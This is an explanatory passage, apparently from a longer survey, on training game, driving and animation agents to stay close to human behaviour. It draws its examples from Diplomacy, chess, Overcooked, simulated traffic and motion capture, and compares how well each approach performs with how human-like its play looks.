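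After many rounds, the policy in step 4 approaches the KL optimum from offline learning, with the average value of each set of orders as the reward. Suppose people choose one set of orders 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and the second set is worth 0.05 more. The program chooses the second set 41% of the time with λ = 1, 52% with λ = 0.1, and almost always with λ = 0.001.

With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the cloned policy and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that policy. With λ = 0.001, it predicted human orders less well than the clone but outperformed search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction. Two agents trained by reinforcement learning without such a penalty in their final choices matched only 29.1% and 37.8% of human orders.

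Unlike in chess and Go, the search did not clearly improve on the clone's predictions in Diplomacy, but a moderate KL penalty made the program stronger without making it less human-like. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that earlier systems with a KL penalty, including AlphaStar, had mostly used it to help exploration, not to model people.

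### Strength, thinking time and players' opinions

Allie, the chess program in the table of predictions, shows that move-matching accuracy is a poor indicator of the level of play. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained it on 91 million human games to predict moves, thinking times, resignations and results. They then had it play 7,483 games against 2,412 people online, with several versions set to match the opponent's rating.

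Without search, Allie scored only 11.1% against players rated above 2400, although its move predictions were the best available at the time. The researchers added a search that looks at more continuations in positions where Allie predicts a person would think for longer. Move-prediction accuracy rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%, but Allie's performance rating against 2500-rated players rose from 2136 to 2528. A single blunder can lose a game but is only 2.5% of a player's moves in a 40-move game. Averaged over all levels, the gap between Allie's rating and its opponents' fell from 127 points to 49, compared with 80 for a search of the same average length that ignored predicted thinking time.

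Allie's predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with people's. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player had resigned, and in 0.1% of the positions where the human player had played on.

Many players said Allie felt human, but others complained that it blundered late in the game or thought too long when only one move was reasonable. The complaint about late blunders is surprising, because Allie's move predictions become more accurate as the game goes on. All the players knew they were facing a program, which may have affected what they noticed. Zhang and colleagues say a proper test would hide this from the players.

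### Working with a human partner

A program that plans for the best possible opponent in a competitive game will do no worse against a weaker one, but planning for a perfect partner in a cooperative game can lower the score. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a program chooses a plan worth 8 if its partner responds perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and the two earn only 1.

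They tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks fill a pot with onions, wait for the soup and serve it. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people and used half of the data to train a simulated human by imitation. They then trained three kinds of program by reinforcement learning: one that played with itself, one that played with a population of other programs, and one that played mainly with the simulated human.

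Sixty people then each played with one program in all five kitchens. The program trained with the simulated human earned significantly more reward overall than either of the others. It was clearly better in three kitchens and about equal to the best alternative in the other two. In some cases, it and its human partner earned more than two people playing together.

The programs trained only with other programs developed rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, one of them used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while its human partner filled the other. In a circular corridor, these programs usually acted as if everyone would move in the same direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

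The successful program used an imitation of people to predict its partner and looked for the best response, rather than being trained to act like a person itself. In simulation, a clone that played the game directly usually earned less than this program but more than the self-trained one. The simulated human did not adapt to its partner as real people do, and it sometimes got stuck, so the researchers made it take a random action whenever it did.

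Carroll and colleagues consider another explanation, that practising with an erratic partner simply exposes a program to more situations. If so, the program that practised with a population should have done better than it did, though its partners may not have been varied enough. Later studies tried more varied partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a program that trained with a varied set of self-taught partners but still ignored a person's preference for tomato soup. It added onions and spoiled the orders, because its training partners had differed in how they pursued the highest score but not in what they liked.

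*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested CoMeDi, a program designed to handle many different conventions. In one of the kitchens tested, CoMeDi did better with people than an expert human partner did (p = 0.045). This supports handling varied conventions as an alternative to imitating people, but the result comes from a single kitchen and is only just statistically significant.

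### Driving among people

Road users also depend on shared conventions. A program that learns to drive only among copies of itself has no reason to prefer one side of the road, and it may pass other cars more closely than people find comfortable. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, added a human reference policy to this kind of training. They cloned the reference policy from 30 minutes of recorded driving and then minimised

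(1 − λ) × (reinforcement learning loss) + λ × KL(π_ref‖π)

with λ = 0.06 in their main comparison. The only reward was 1 for reaching the destination. The KL divergence here is in the opposite order from the one in most language-model training, so the penalty is largest when the policy gives almost no probability to something that human drivers often do.

They tested the policies on 10,000 new traffic scenes. In one test the policy controlled every car, and in the other it controlled one car while the rest repeated their recorded movements. The results, in percent of cars, were:

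| Policy | Collisions among copies | Collisions among recorded drivers | Left the road among recorded drivers | Reached the goal among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 14.1 | 14.4 | 19.1 | 44.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.9 | 27.3 | 7.0 | 67.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with the human penalty | 6.4 | 14.7 | 9.3 | 76.3 |

The penalty reduced collisions only slightly when all the cars used the same policy, but nearly halved them among recorded drivers. The clone's collision rate looks as low, but the simulator removes any car that leaves the road, so many of the clone's cars were removed before they could hit anything. The recorded drivers could not brake or swerve to avoid the policy's car, so the test may overstate how often the policy would collide in real traffic.

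On the training scenes, the penalty also reduced the cars' average distance from the recorded human path from 1.32 to 0.54, while the share of cars that reached their goal fell by about one percentage point.

A policy that practised with the human penalty among recorded drivers, instead of copies of itself, collided less often in the second test (11.4%) but also reached its goal less often (72.7%). Human data may not be essential, since the policy described earlier that learned entirely in simulated traffic also did well among recorded drivers. Its training was far longer and more varied, so the two results are compatible, and a small amount of human data may replace a great deal of practice.

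### Movement that looks natural

Animators want simulated characters to complete tasks while moving like people. A reward for reaching a target does not describe natural movement, and people find it difficult to write a formula that does. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, learned this part of the reward from recordings of human motion, using a variant of GAIL. Their *adversarial motion prior* is a classifier that judges pairs of successive poses. It does not need to know which forces the person applied, which motion recordings don't show. The total reward at each step is

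0.5 × task reward + 0.5 × style reward

The classifier D learns to output 1 for recorded motion and −1 for the character's motion, and the style reward is

max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

This score is 1 for a pair of poses that the classifier classifies as human motion, 0.75 when the classifier's output is 0, and 0 for a pair it confidently rejects. The recordings don't have to show the task. Given separate clips of walking and punching, a character learned to walk up to a target and punch it. Another character, trained partly on clips of people getting up from the floor, learned to roll when it fell forward, although none of the clips showed this.

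The choice of recordings can limit performance. In one task, a character had to move in a given direction at speeds from 1 to 5 metres per second. With recordings of walking, jogging and running, it earned 0.90 of the maximum return and changed its gait to suit the speed. With only walking recordings, it earned 0.46 because it never learned to run. With only running recordings, it earned 0.63 because it could not move slowly enough.

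Peng and colleagues describe the best movements as nearly indistinguishable from recordings of people, but they supported this with videos and measured differences in pose, not with blind comparisons by human judges. A character can also look natural at every moment while its overall mix of movements differs from the recordings. The researchers found that a character trained on many kinds of motion may imitate only a few of them. When the only clip showed a front flip, the character learned to shuffle forward without falling instead.

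### When copying people is worth the cost

A policy that imitates people also copies their mistakes. A KL penalty treats mistakes and useful conventions alike, so only the reward can separate them. Suppose drivers follow a bad habit 30% of the time, and the habit lowers the reward by 0.1. Under the formula for the KL optimum, the policy follows the habit 14% of the time with a penalty weight of λ = 0.1 and 28% of the time with λ = 1. If the reward does not include the harm, the policy follows the habit 30% of the time for any λ.

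Cornelisse and Vinitsky found this kind of correction in their driving experiment. When they replayed the recorded human actions in the simulator, more than 12% of the cars left the road, compared with 2% to 4% for the policies trained with the human penalty. Some of these errors came from inferring steering and acceleration from the cars' recorded positions, not from the drivers. But the policies were rewarded only for reaching their destination, so a habit such as following too closely would lower the reward only when it led to a crash.

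The results also depend on which people the program learns from. Allie learned from fast online games, and Zhang and colleagues say that players with more time to think would be harder to model. A program trained on one group's habits may also be less predictable to another group.

Whether human-likeness is worth a loss in performance depends on who has to respond to the behaviour. A Go program can win with moves nobody expects, as AlphaGo Zero did, even though it predicted professionals' moves less well than a network trained on human games. A chess program for practice should make the mistakes its users' opponents will make. When four drivers arrive at a junction together, a car that follows the local custom is safer than one that follows a cleverer rule the other drivers don't know.

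The effect of staying close to human behaviour on performance also varies. In the driving experiment, it reduced the share of successful trips by about one percentage point, while in Diplomacy, search with a mild penalty for departing from human play scored higher than search without one. The character trained only on recordings of walking lost about half of the possible return. More varied recordings removed most of that loss, so a large loss may mean that the examples of human behaviour are too narrow for the task.
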